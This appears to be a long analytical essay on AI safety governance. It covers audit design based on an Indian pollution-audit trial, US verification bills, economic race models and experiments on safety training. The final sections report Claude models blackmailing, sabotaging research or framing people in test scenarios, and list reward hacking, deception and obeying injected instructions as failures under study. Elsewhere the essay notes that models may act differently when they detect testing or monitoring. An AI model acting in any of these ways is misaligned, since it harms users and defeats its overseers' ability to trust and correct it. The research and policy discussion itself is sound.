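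Casey and her colleagues wrote down in advance which outcomes they would test. They show that by choosing among their many measures afterwards, they could have presented the programme as either strengthening or weakening village institutions. The quality of an institution is harder to measure than the dust in a chimney, so researchers have more room to select results in this way.

The Indian reform may have worked because it changed what people gained by lying, whereas the one in Sierra Leone called for new habits and did little to change who held power in the villages. But the trials also tested different things. Casey and her colleagues tested whether villages would behave differently after the organizers had gone. The Indian researchers compared auditors while the new rules were still in force, and nobody would expect those auditors to stay honest if factories hired them again.

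Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews use the term *isomorphic mimicry* for an institution that looks like it works but doesn't do its job. The idea of mimicry comes from biology, where some harmless snakes gain protection by looking like venomous ones. Similarly, a government can please donors by founding an anti-corruption agency that never prosecutes anyone important. Gujarat's old audit system fits the description well. It had certificates, limits on how long an auditor could serve a client, and severe penalties, but the regulator learned almost nothing from its reports.

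### Proposals for auditing AI companies

Frontier developers already let some outsiders test their models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing these informal arrangements with audits. Independent experts would use confidential information to check a company's claims about safety and security and to judge its practices against a standard. Miles Brundage used to lead policy work at OpenAI and now runs an institute that promotes such audits. Casper is among the paper's many co-authors.

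The paper proposes four levels of assurance. Auditors at the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. Auditors at the second level see more confidential information and examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Auditors at the highest level could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers and say that nobody can yet carry out the top two.

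Current AI testing falls well short of this. Outside testers usually have a few days to a few weeks, under confidential contracts whose terms the developer can strongly influence. They rarely see a model's internal workings or training data. They also know that if a finding embarrasses the developer, they could lose access to its next model. The auditors in Gujarat depended on their clients for money. AI testers also depend on theirs for access, so a central pool of money would not make them independent unless they also had a right to examine the models.

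Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit, that people wait before moving between companies and audit firms, and that standard contracts make it harder to shop for a friendly auditor. They also warn against depending on one client for too much income. Other industries often limit each client's share to 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees. A firm whose only clients were six frontier developers paying equal fees would get almost 17% from each, which exceeds both limits.

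The paper also calls for a body to inspect the auditors themselves, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Congress created that board after the accounting scandal at Enron, an energy company. Such a body could serve the same purpose as Gujarat's surprise visits if it repeated some of the auditors' tests. But the American reform still let companies hire their own auditors, and Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no market in which the audited party didn't hire its own auditor.

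Brundage and colleagues are more cautious about payment. They warn that auditors paid by their clients may approve them without real scrutiny, and they list alternatives such as payment by insurers, a levy on the industry or a pool run by a regulator. They cite the Gujarat trial as one of the few pieces of evidence on such alternatives. They do not recommend a particular method, but call for urgent research, with progress by the end of 2026.

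In December 2026, the Trump administration's AI task force and company leaders gave developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. The six companies involved are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report describing the underlying accord as nonbinding. If each company chooses and pays its auditor, the arrangement will share the central weakness of Gujarat's old system but lack that system's legal penalties.

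### Licensed verifiers

Several American bills and state laws would formalize outside checks by using *independent verification organizations*, private bodies that a government licenses to assess AI developers. Other proposals give the government more of the work.

| Proposal | Who would check the developer | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | Introduced in the House in July, since revised; not law |
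| Connecticut's pilot | Up to five private verifiers approved by the state | Law since spring 2026 |
| California's SB 813 | Private bodies accredited by the attorney general | Failed in the 2026 session |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers, with government approval before release | Proposed in the Senate; not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Discussion draft |

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill, introduced on 23 July by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, with five co-sponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had worked on the bill with Obernolte, has since produced a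 revised version that he has not formally joined.

The argument for licensed verifiers starts from the fact that legislators and agencies understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them. A detailed safety rule may also be out of date soon after it passes. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the idea, describes a model in which the government decides what outcomes it wants and expert organizations compete to verify whether AI systems achieve them. Companies would choose whether to take part, and those that did would gain a mark of trust and more certainty about their legal position.

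A Fortune commentary (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act by comparing AI with older industries. Boeing doesn't decide alone whether its planes are ready to fly, drug companies don't have the final word on their own clinical trials, and public companies need outside auditors for their accounts. But these examples support different arrangements, because government agencies approve planes and drugs, whereas companies choose and pay their auditors, and Enron's accounts had passed an outside audit.

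*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay that the Institute for Law & AI also published, objects to this feature. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers, who would audit their handling of risk and report to federal overseers. Under this bill and the state schemes, developers would typically select and pay the organization that certifies them, so a verifier that set demanding standards could lose clients to one that didn't.

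The evidence from Gujarat supports the objection. Licences, professional qualifications and reports to a regulator are useful, but the old audit system had all of them. It also had competition, which drove the price of an audit below the cost of doing one properly. The FRONTIER Act and Connecticut's pilot would need to add something like random assignment or payment from a common fund to reproduce what distinguished the new system from the old. Connecticut has a further reason to do so, because certification there will give companies some, but not complete, protection in court, which makes a certificate from a lenient verifier more valuable.

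Defenders of licensed verifiers can fairly reply that AI has few potential auditors and that each would have a reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues agree that reputation may work better in a concentrated market, but add that even very concentrated markets in the United States have failed to ensure reliable reporting without supervision.

### Insurance instead of a referee

The Institute for Law & AI instead proposes making developers buy liability insurance. Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage. An insurer that covers the whole loss must charge at least $10 million a year to break even. If it accepts the company's assurance that the chance is only 0.1% and charges $1 million, it will lose $9 million a year on average. A verifier who made the same mistake would lose nothing unless somebody discovered the error.

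Insurance would give the assessor a financial reason to be accurate, as the bonus did in Gujarat. The developer could still choose its insurer, but an insurer that competed by being lenient would risk its own money.

This works less well for the largest disasters. If an accident did $100 billion of damage and the policy covered only $1 billion, the insurer would have little reason to care about the other 99% of the loss. Insurers also learn slowly from rare events. With a 1% annual risk, there is about a 90% chance that ten years will pass without a claim, so a careless insurer could look successful for that long. And if Nielsen is right that many harms from very advanced AI will be impossible to trace to one company, nobody will be able to make a claim for them.

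Insurers would also have to learn what is happening inside AI companies. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, which mostly concerns businesses that use AI, finds that insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist. Cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature, and insurers still never developed ways to verify their customers' security well enough to make them improve it. Mandatory insurance for developers would therefore still need auditors, but they could work for the insurer, which loses money when they are wrong.

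### Government approval and government evaluators

The MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require a developer to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) say in *The strongest AI bills yet* that this would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. The government would still rely on private verifiers for the testing, so its decisions would depend on the quality of their reports. In Gujarat, the regulator had strong powers but could make little use of its auditors' reports while factories were hiring the auditors.

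The draft SAFE AI Act would go further by putting government evaluators inside the companies. They would test models before a developer released them or used them internally, and the models would have to meet government standards. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy, support the draft. They first published an outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Jacobs's office.

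Of these proposals, the SAFE AI Act most clearly takes the choice of assessor away from the developer. But Gujarat introduced private auditors because its court believed government inspectors had failed. Evaluators who work inside a company for years may come to share its staff's views or hope to join them. A regulator could rotate the evaluators and have a separate team repeat a random sample of their tests, as the engineers did in India.

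The government would also need enough capable people. Brundage and colleagues estimate that organizations specializing in safety evaluation have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has substantially fewer resources. The draft would give that centre wide powers, including making companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues call the draft the strongest of the three federal proposals but worry that most of its measures would take 18 months to begin. A new regulator could use that time to recruit, but developers might release several generations of models before it was ready.

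The consequences of a bad report matter as much as who writes it. All three federal proposals would let the government block dangerous models, but the revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so a developer could receive an honest, critical audit without having broken any specific federal standard. It might then change little, like the Indian plants that were slightly above the pollution limit and had little to fear. In September, the advocacy group ARI (2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in asking the Senate for both mandatory audits and enforceable government standards.

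Developers are also trying to influence these laws. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. The plants in the Indian trial were small or medium-sized businesses with far less influence over the law than Anthropic has.

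### What an AI auditor would measure

The measurement is the hardest part of the Indian design to copy. The legal limit for dust and soot was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors and engineers measured at the same outlet with the same equipment and procedures, usually within days of each other. Pollution varies from day to day, so a single difference between their readings proved little, but an auditor whose readings were consistently lower than the engineers' was probably cheating. The researchers could therefore calculate each auditor's accuracy and base pay on it.

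AI safety has no measure equivalent to milligrams of pollutant per cubic metre. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), defines a catastrophic risk partly by its results, such as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in property damage from one incident. These thresholds are clear, but an auditor has to estimate the chance of such an incident before it happens. Brundage and colleagues note that assessors use different scenarios, scoring methods and ideas of acceptable risk. Two honest auditors could disagree about the same model, and a regulator that rewarded agreement might only encourage them to copy each other.

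The problem also affects what a law can require. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation and found that the blueprint's most important requirements, including outside audits, rely on methods that don't yet exist. Institutional change depends most directly on technical work here, because requiring an audit by law does not produce a test that reliably finds deception.

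Some supporters of verification want to go beyond checking whether a company keeps its promises. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a member of Fathom compares verification to an independent crash test of the product. Crash tests are useful because engineers know roughly how hitting a barrier in a test compares with a crash on the road. Researchers know much less about how an AI model's behaviour in a test relates to its behaviour in use, especially if the model detects that it is being tested.

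Factories can behave differently under observation as well. Ordinary audits in Gujarat were scheduled in advance, so a plant could switch on its filters for the day. Unannounced visits made this harder. The equivalent for AI would be a test that the model cannot distinguish from ordinary use, which is much harder to arrange than an unannounced visit.

Random assignment would also be more difficult for AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, all qualified to do much the same work. AI evaluators specialize. Apollo Research, for example, looks for deception, while SecureBio studies biological risks. If a regulator assigned evaluators at random, it might send experts on deception to assess biological risks. It could instead assign them randomly within each specialty, provided that each had several competent organizations.

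Nobody could repeat the Indian trial on whole AI companies, because there are too few of them. Suppose a regulator imposed new audit rules on three of six developers, chosen at random, and all three then turned out safer than all the others. There are 20 ways to choose three developers from six, so even if the rules did nothing, that result would occur by chance one time in twenty. Any less perfect pattern would be weaker evidence.

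A regulator could learn more by randomizing who does individual checks. Many of the claims an auditor checks are factual, such as whether the company ran the tests it reported, whether the model it released is the one it tested, and who can copy the model's files. For each new model, the regulator could assign these checks to qualified auditors at random, pay the auditors from a common fund, and have a second team repeat a fifth of the work. Within a few years it would have hundreds of comparisons and could see which auditors missed things. That would make it harder for a company to lie about its precautions, though experts would still have to judge whether those precautions were adequate.

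## Economic models of how much safety companies buy

A company decides how careful to be by comparing the cost of safety with what an accident would cost it, and economists write that comparison as a formula. Nobody has measured most of the quantities in these formulas for frontier developers, so the formulas cannot be used to predict what OpenAI or Anthropic will do. But they show how much a conclusion about competition and safety depends on assumptions that people often leave unstated.

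### One company and the harm it may cause

Suppose a company is about to release a model that could cause an accident with $10 billion of harm. If the company spends s million dollars on safety, the chance of the accident is 1/(10 + s). With no spending the chance is 10%, and each extra million reduces it by less than the one before. Let L be the loss, in millions of dollars, that would fall on the company itself. A company that cares only about its average costs will choose s to minimize

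s + L/(10 + s).

It should keep spending until another million on safety saves only a million in average losses. That happens when (10 + s)² = L, so

s = √L − 10.

If the company bears $400 million of an accident's $10 billion in harm, mostly through lost customers, it spends $10 million on safety and accepts a 5% chance of an accident. If it had to bear all the harm, it would spend $90 million and cut the chance to 1%. The extra $80 million would prevent $400 million of harm on average, but 96% of that benefit would go to other people.

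A liability rule makes the company count other people's losses too, but only up to the value of what it owns. If it owns $2.5 billion, it behaves as if L were 2,500.

| Arrangement | Loss the company counts | Safety spending | Chance of accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0.4 billion | $10 million | 5% |
| Liability, company owns $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $40 million | 2% |
| Liability, company can pay for everything | $10 billion | $90 million | 1% |
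| Full insurance, premium depends on precautions | $10 billion | $90 million | 1% |
| Full insurance, same premium whatever it does | $0.4 billion | $10 million | 5% |

If the possible harm were $100 billion, the company with $2.5 billion would still spend $40 million on safety, but it would spend about $306 million if it had to pay for all the harm. Liability is therefore least effective at getting companies to spend enough on safety when the possible disaster is largest.

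Compulsory insurance can fill the gap if the insurer can see the company's precautions. Each million spent on safety then lowers the premium, which is $96 million when the company spends $90 million. If the insurer cannot see the precautions, it has to charge every company the same premium, so the company goes back to spending $10 million and the insurer has to charge $480 million to break even.

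A fine after an accident has the same limit as liability, because a bankrupt company cannot pay it. A fine for poor precautions, imposed before anything goes wrong, can be much smaller. Without liability, spending $10 million on precautions costs the company $30 million in total once its average losses are included, and spending $90 million costs it $94 million. A regulator that always caught underspending could enforce the higher level with any fine above $64 million. If it caught only half the cases, it would need a fine above $128 million, which the company could still pay. But the regulator would have to recognize poor precautions, and AI auditors cannot yet do that reliably.

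### Two companies in a race

Suppose two companies compete for a market worth $100 billion, and each can be careful or rush. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one rushes, it wins 80% of the time. Rushing can also cause a disaster that leaves both with nothing. With a less dangerous technology, the chance of disaster is 10% if one company rushes and 20% if both do. With a more dangerous one, the chances are 40% and 50%. The table gives the average gains.

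| | Less dangerous technology | More dangerous technology |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | $50 billion each | $50 billion each |
| Only one rushes | $72 billion for it, $18 billion for its rival | $48 billion for it, $12 billion for its rival |
| Both rush | $40 billion each | $25 billion each |

With the less dangerous technology, each company does better by rushing, whether or not its rival rushes. So both rush, and each ends up $10 billion poorer than if both had been careful. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same problem among AI companies. They all invest less in safety than they would like, and their positions in the race stay roughly the same.

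With the more dangerous technology, a company facing a careful rival does slightly better by being careful too. But a company that expects its rival to rush gets $25 billion by rushing and only $12 billion by being careful. So both companies may be careful or both may rush, depending on what each expects of the other. If a second rushing company raised the chance of disaster to 80%, rushing alongside a rival would bring in only $10 billion. That is less than the $12 billion from being careful, so a company would be careful even if its rival rushed.

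In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find the same three patterns in a game where two firms keep choosing how fast to advance while safety improves at a fixed rate. The firms always end up racing when the risk of disaster is low and always end up holding back when it is high. In between, either can happen. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they cannot see clearly whether a rival has stopped, they fall into a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to give up.

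Institutions therefore need to do different things in the two columns of the table. A promise to be careful must be backed by a penalty when the technology is less dangerous, but reliable proof that the rival is being careful could be enough when it is more dangerous. In both cases the companies count only their own losses, so a disaster that hurt the public but left the companies solvent would not slow them down.

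### More teams, and what they know

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race among any number of teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended, and if it doesn't, there is a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

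In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If all n teams choose the same safety level s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But the team also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases where it wins. The gain and the cost balance when se/μ = 1/n, so

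s = μ/(en),

or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. It rises with enmity and with the number of teams, and falls as μ grows, because cutting safety gains little where skill decides the race.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases in which teams know their own capability or everyone's. With e set at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

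| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 2 | Five teams, μ = 2 | Two teams, μ = 10 | Five teams, μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

The risk is lowest in every column when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A leading team that knows a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead, while a team that knows nothing cannot tell when doing so would help it win. More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case the weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

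Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion about information. They favour transparency about what firms have built internally, because hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain in their game. The results probably differ because the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once, so they can use information only to judge how much safety to give up. Firms that choose repeatedly can speed up when they see a rival cheating, which gives the rival a reason not to cheat. Frontier developers release several models a year, which looks more like the repeated game. But a developer that believed its next model would give it a permanent lead might behave as if it had only one choice left.

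Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts illustrative numbers on a race among three companies while AI is speeding up AI research. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time, but a company will accept another month of delay only if the month reduces the total hazard, meaning the monthly risks added together, by at least

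Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of companies, and r, the cost of waiting, is 0.25% a month. The term κ measures how much a month's lead improves a company's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three companies, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the threshold is about 8.3%. For the companies themselves, a rule that slowed all three equally would be worth adopting at a threshold of only 0.25%, because none of them would fall behind.

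In this example, the race carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and a common rule would lower it to 6%. If one company alone slowed to the pace set by that rule, its rivals would slow down somewhat, but the chance would still be 57%. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, instead of estimating it. The model cannot reproduce the assumed race if the starting risk is below about 12%. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, although those answers don't assume a full-speed race. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight. The more useful result is that one company slowing alone reduces the risk only about a quarter as much as a rule that binds every company.

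### Customers who pay for reliability

In these races, safety only slows a company down. But a company can also win business by supplying a reliable product, which many customers want. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies a provider that sells a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Safety training by the provider helps every agency, while training by one agency helps only that agency.

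If the provider's training is not already enough, an agency adds its own until the total reaches

(βbA/λ)^(1/(1 + β)).

Here λ is the price of training data, b is the cost of the errors that training can remove, and β measures how fast errors fall as data increases. A is the profit an agency loses when its costs rise. If β is 1, the formula is a square root, like the one for the single company, with bA/λ in place of L.

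Competition makes A larger. An agency with fewer errors has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. The agency counts this as a gain, although much of it is the rivals' loss. If five agencies offer fairly similar services, 0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1, A is 3.7 times what it would be if they were maximizing their joint profit, and with β at 1 each agency reaches a safety level 1.9 times as high. The wish to take business from rivals raises safety here because customers prefer the agency that makes fewer mistakes, whereas in a race it lowers safety.

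However, adding competitors can make products less safe. In the same example, going from two agencies to five lowers each one's safety level by about 20%, because each sells less and so has less to gain from preventing errors. The provider may also do too little training, because it must bargain over its fees and receives only part of the benefit it creates.

Tsoy finds that moving existing liability from the agencies to the provider wouldn't raise safety, because the provider would charge higher fees and everyone would invest as much as before. Adding new liability does raise safety if training can prevent most of the accidents. If it can't, the extra cost may shrink the business so much that firms invest less.

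Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risk, and the level of safety that maximizes industry profit may be far below what the public would want. Its results are therefore compatible with Nielsen's view that companies mostly pay for the safety that customers notice.

### When a safety rule lowers safety

Most AI products pass through more than one company, so a rule on one company can change what the others do. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general system and a specialist that adapts it, for example for use in medicine. The developer raises safety from zero to some level, at a cost equal to the square of that level. The specialist can raise it further, at a cost equal to the square of the increase. Revenue equals the final level of safety, and in the simplest version the two companies split the revenue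 equally.

With no rule, the developer raises safety to 0.25 and the specialist then raises it to 0.50. The developer earns 0.1875, which is 0.25 in revenue minus 0.0625 in costs. It would earn less by doing nothing, because the specialist would then stop at 0.25 and the developer's half of the revenue would be 0.125.

Now suppose a law requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.40, which it already exceeds. The developer can now do nothing and rely on the specialist to meet the legal minimum. The developer earns 0.20, which is more than before, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.40. In Laufer and colleagues' own example, the companies also renegotiate how they share the revenue, and a minimum of 0.49 lowers safety only from 0.50 to 0.49.

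Regulating both companies can avoid this. If the law requires 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the specialist, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. The companies couldn't get this result by simply promising to do the same, because once the developer had done its part, the specialist would gain by doing less than it had agreed. Companies may therefore have a selfish reason to ask for regulation.

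Tsoy finds no such backfiring, even when a rule applies only to the firms that use the model. One likely reason is that Tsoy's provider does its safety work before negotiating its fee, so it can charge customers for the compliance costs it has saved them. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies agree how to share revenue before the developer does its safety work. Which result applies to a real industry may depend on how its contracts work. The federal bills described in the previous section mainly regulate developers, so they are less likely to backfire in this way than a law that covered only hospitals or banks using AI.

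### What a better method changes

A technical fix changes the relation between spending and risk. If a new method makes each dollar of safety spending four times as effective, the chance of an accident becomes 1/(10 + 4s). The company in the earlier example, which would itself lose $400 million in an accident, now does best by spending $7.5 million instead of $10 million, and the chance of an accident still falls from 5% to 2.5%.

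The new method also lowers the amount a company must stand to lose before it buys any safety, from $100 million to $25 million, so some companies that had spent nothing would start spending.

But the company also has to decide whether to release the product. Suppose the product would earn $25 million before safety spending and accident losses. With the old method, those costs average $30 million, so the company keeps the product off the market. With the new method, they fall to $17.5 million, and the company releases it. The chance of the $10 billion accident then rises from zero to 2.5%, for an average harm of $250 million, ten times what the product earns. If the company had to bear the full harm, it wouldn't release the product even with the new method, because its costs would be $97.5 million.

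Krueger calls this danger zone the "ditch of danger". A badly aligned system is of little use, so nobody has much reason to deploy it. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful before its makers understand it well enough to trust it. Companies then have a strong reason to deploy it anyway, because most of the risk falls on other people. Krueger's argument concerns systems that would otherwise have stayed unused, whereas Casper's argument about the Jevons paradox concerned how widely people use safer systems.

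Krueger imagines earning a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With about eight billion people alive, that is an expected 8,000 deaths per release. He thinks that if such systems exist, everyone will probably die very quickly. But at those odds, it would take nearly 700,000 independent releases to reach an even chance of extinction, so his conclusion requires either many more releases than companies now make or a much larger risk from each. His argument is also consistent with continuing alignment research, since a method good enough to make the system trustworthy would avoid this problem. A partial improvement does net harm only if it leads to enough dangerous releases to outweigh the added safety of products that companies would have released anyway.

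A race can also cancel part of the benefit of better safety research. In Gan's example, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if companies kept the same pace. But companies speed up because the danger is lower, so the chance falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tested, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. Better safety research still helps in this model, but the model assumes that companies will build the technology regardless, so it can't be used to test Krueger's argument.

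Government support for safety can also have mixed effects. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competing developers that divide their spending between safety and performance. Subsidizing a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals often reduces the danger, but subsidizing one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious can often increase it. A government that gave cheap computing power to the developer with the best reputation for safety could therefore increase the danger if its rivals were nearly as safety-conscious.

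### Rules for AI agents

Some researchers want to apply incentives to AI agents themselves (systems that plan and act with little supervision). Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Institutional AI* that agents which behave well alone may still collude when they interact, for example by dividing a market between them. They propose a "governance graph", a formal map of who may act, what monitors can observe, which actions draw penalties and how the system records evidence. The system monitors agents as they work, and its rewards and sanctions are meant to make following the rules an agent's best option.

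Such a system is both a technical fix and an institution, because software would enforce rules on the agents while people decided the rules. To deter violations, its penalties would have to be set in the same way as fines on a company. If monitors catch half of all violations, the penalty must exceed twice what the agent gains by breaking the rule. The agent's training must also lead it to avoid the penalty, and an agent that can tell when it is being monitored may break the rules only when it isn't. A developer racing its competitors would still have to decide whether these controls were worth the delay.

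### Evidence that could choose between the models

Whether competition raises or lowers safety depends mostly on how much a company gains by releasing a model earlier and how much customers will pay for a safer one. Gan assumes that a one-year lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. Researchers could check this by comparing release dates with later sales, though they would have to separate the effect of being early from the effect of having a better model. To measure demand for safety, they could offer business customers randomly varied combinations of price, speed and error rate, or count how many customers leave after a public failure.

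Researchers would also need to know how companies respond to each other. Dated records of safety tests could show whether a company shortens its testing after a rival's surprise release, but most of these records are internal. Contracts between developers and their customers would help settle Tsoy's disagreement with Laufer and colleagues, since they would show who pays for safety work and when the parties agree on the price.

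Laboratory games can test parts of the theory sooner. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used a repeated race in which risky moves sped up a player's progress but added to that player's own risk. The maximum risk differed across three versions of the game. Falling behind led players to make unsafe choices. If companies behave the same way, regulators should worry about developers that are falling behind as well as the leader. But company boards may behave differently, because they have more time, more advisers and far more money at stake than players in an experiment.

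The relation between safety spending and risk is the hardest to measure. A developer can count how often a chatbot gives bad advice before and after extra training, but has no such data for a catastrophe that has never happened, and a curve fitted to common errors may predict rare ones poorly. Evidence could therefore support Tsoy's model for everyday reliability without showing how much companies spend to prevent catastrophes.

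## Controlled experiments on technical safety methods

Researchers can measure how a particular safety method changes a model's behaviour in tests, and do so more precisely than economists can measure a programme's effect on a village. But nobody can yet measure how safety spending changes the chance of a catastrophe.

An AI model is a file of numbers, so the copy a researcher trains and the copy left alone start out identical. A lottery makes groups of villages alike only on average. Training one copy also cannot affect the other, whereas deworming pupils in Busia affected children in other schools. The researcher can also put both copies through the same situation thousands of times. Suppose the original misbehaves in 22% of runs and the trained copy in 15%. With 100 runs of each, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. With 1,000 runs of each, it would do so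 less than once in 10,000 times, which gives far more certainty than the Kenyan teacher trial did.

Extra runs only make researchers more certain about the situations they tested, though. Running one scenario 1,000 times is like giving one school the same exam 1,000 times, which measures that school's average very precisely but provides no information about other schools.

### Training on reasons

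Kutasov and colleagues tried to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. They used three test scenarios in which an AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Many of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, which could not have read about the scenarios because it finished its basic training before Anthropic published them. It misbehaved in 22% of runs on average.

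The researchers first generated dilemmas structured like the test, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI resisted temptation, and trained the model to imitate them. Misbehaviour fell only to 15%. Training on new examples in which the AI also discussed its values worked much better. To produce these examples, the researchers gave the AI extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and leave final decisions to people, then deleted the instructions before training.

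| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the three scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | | 22% |
| Imitations of the test, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Imitations of the test, in which it also reasons about its values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

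The advice examples matched the best imitations with about one twenty-eighth as many tokens (the word fragments in which developers measure text). They did so even though they were ordinary conversations and the test required the AI to act on its own.

Claude wrote the advice examples by drafting a user's problem, improving the draft, answering it, and then rewriting the answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped improving the drafts, misbehaviour was 2%, within the margin of error of the result from the full process. When they skipped the final rewriting, it was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. A developer can test a step this way by leaving it out and training another copy of the model, whereas testing the parts of the graduation programme separately would have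 required many more households.

Experiments on models can also help explain a failure. Kutasov and colleagues suspected that when Claude's safety training didn't cover a situation, it drew on stories in its earliest training data and behaved like an AI in science fiction. When they replaced the name Claude with another name in one scenario, the AI misbehaved more often. They then trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave admirably. In one experiment, this training cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't written to address blackmail. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, and they say they don't know which features of the stories matter.

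### Automated researchers against human ones

Kutasov and colleagues improved their method by trying many versions of the training data. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents did this work. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to correct ten failures, one at a time, in small models that anyone can download. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and shared the score with the other four. The rules barred agents from using test questions or copying a stronger model's answers. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

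For each benchmark, a standard test with an automatic score, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

A model that rises from 40% to 85% has closed 75% of the gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each. A geometric mean is zero if any share is zero, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an earlier version of the study, gives the result for each failure.

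| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States, under pressure, something it knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
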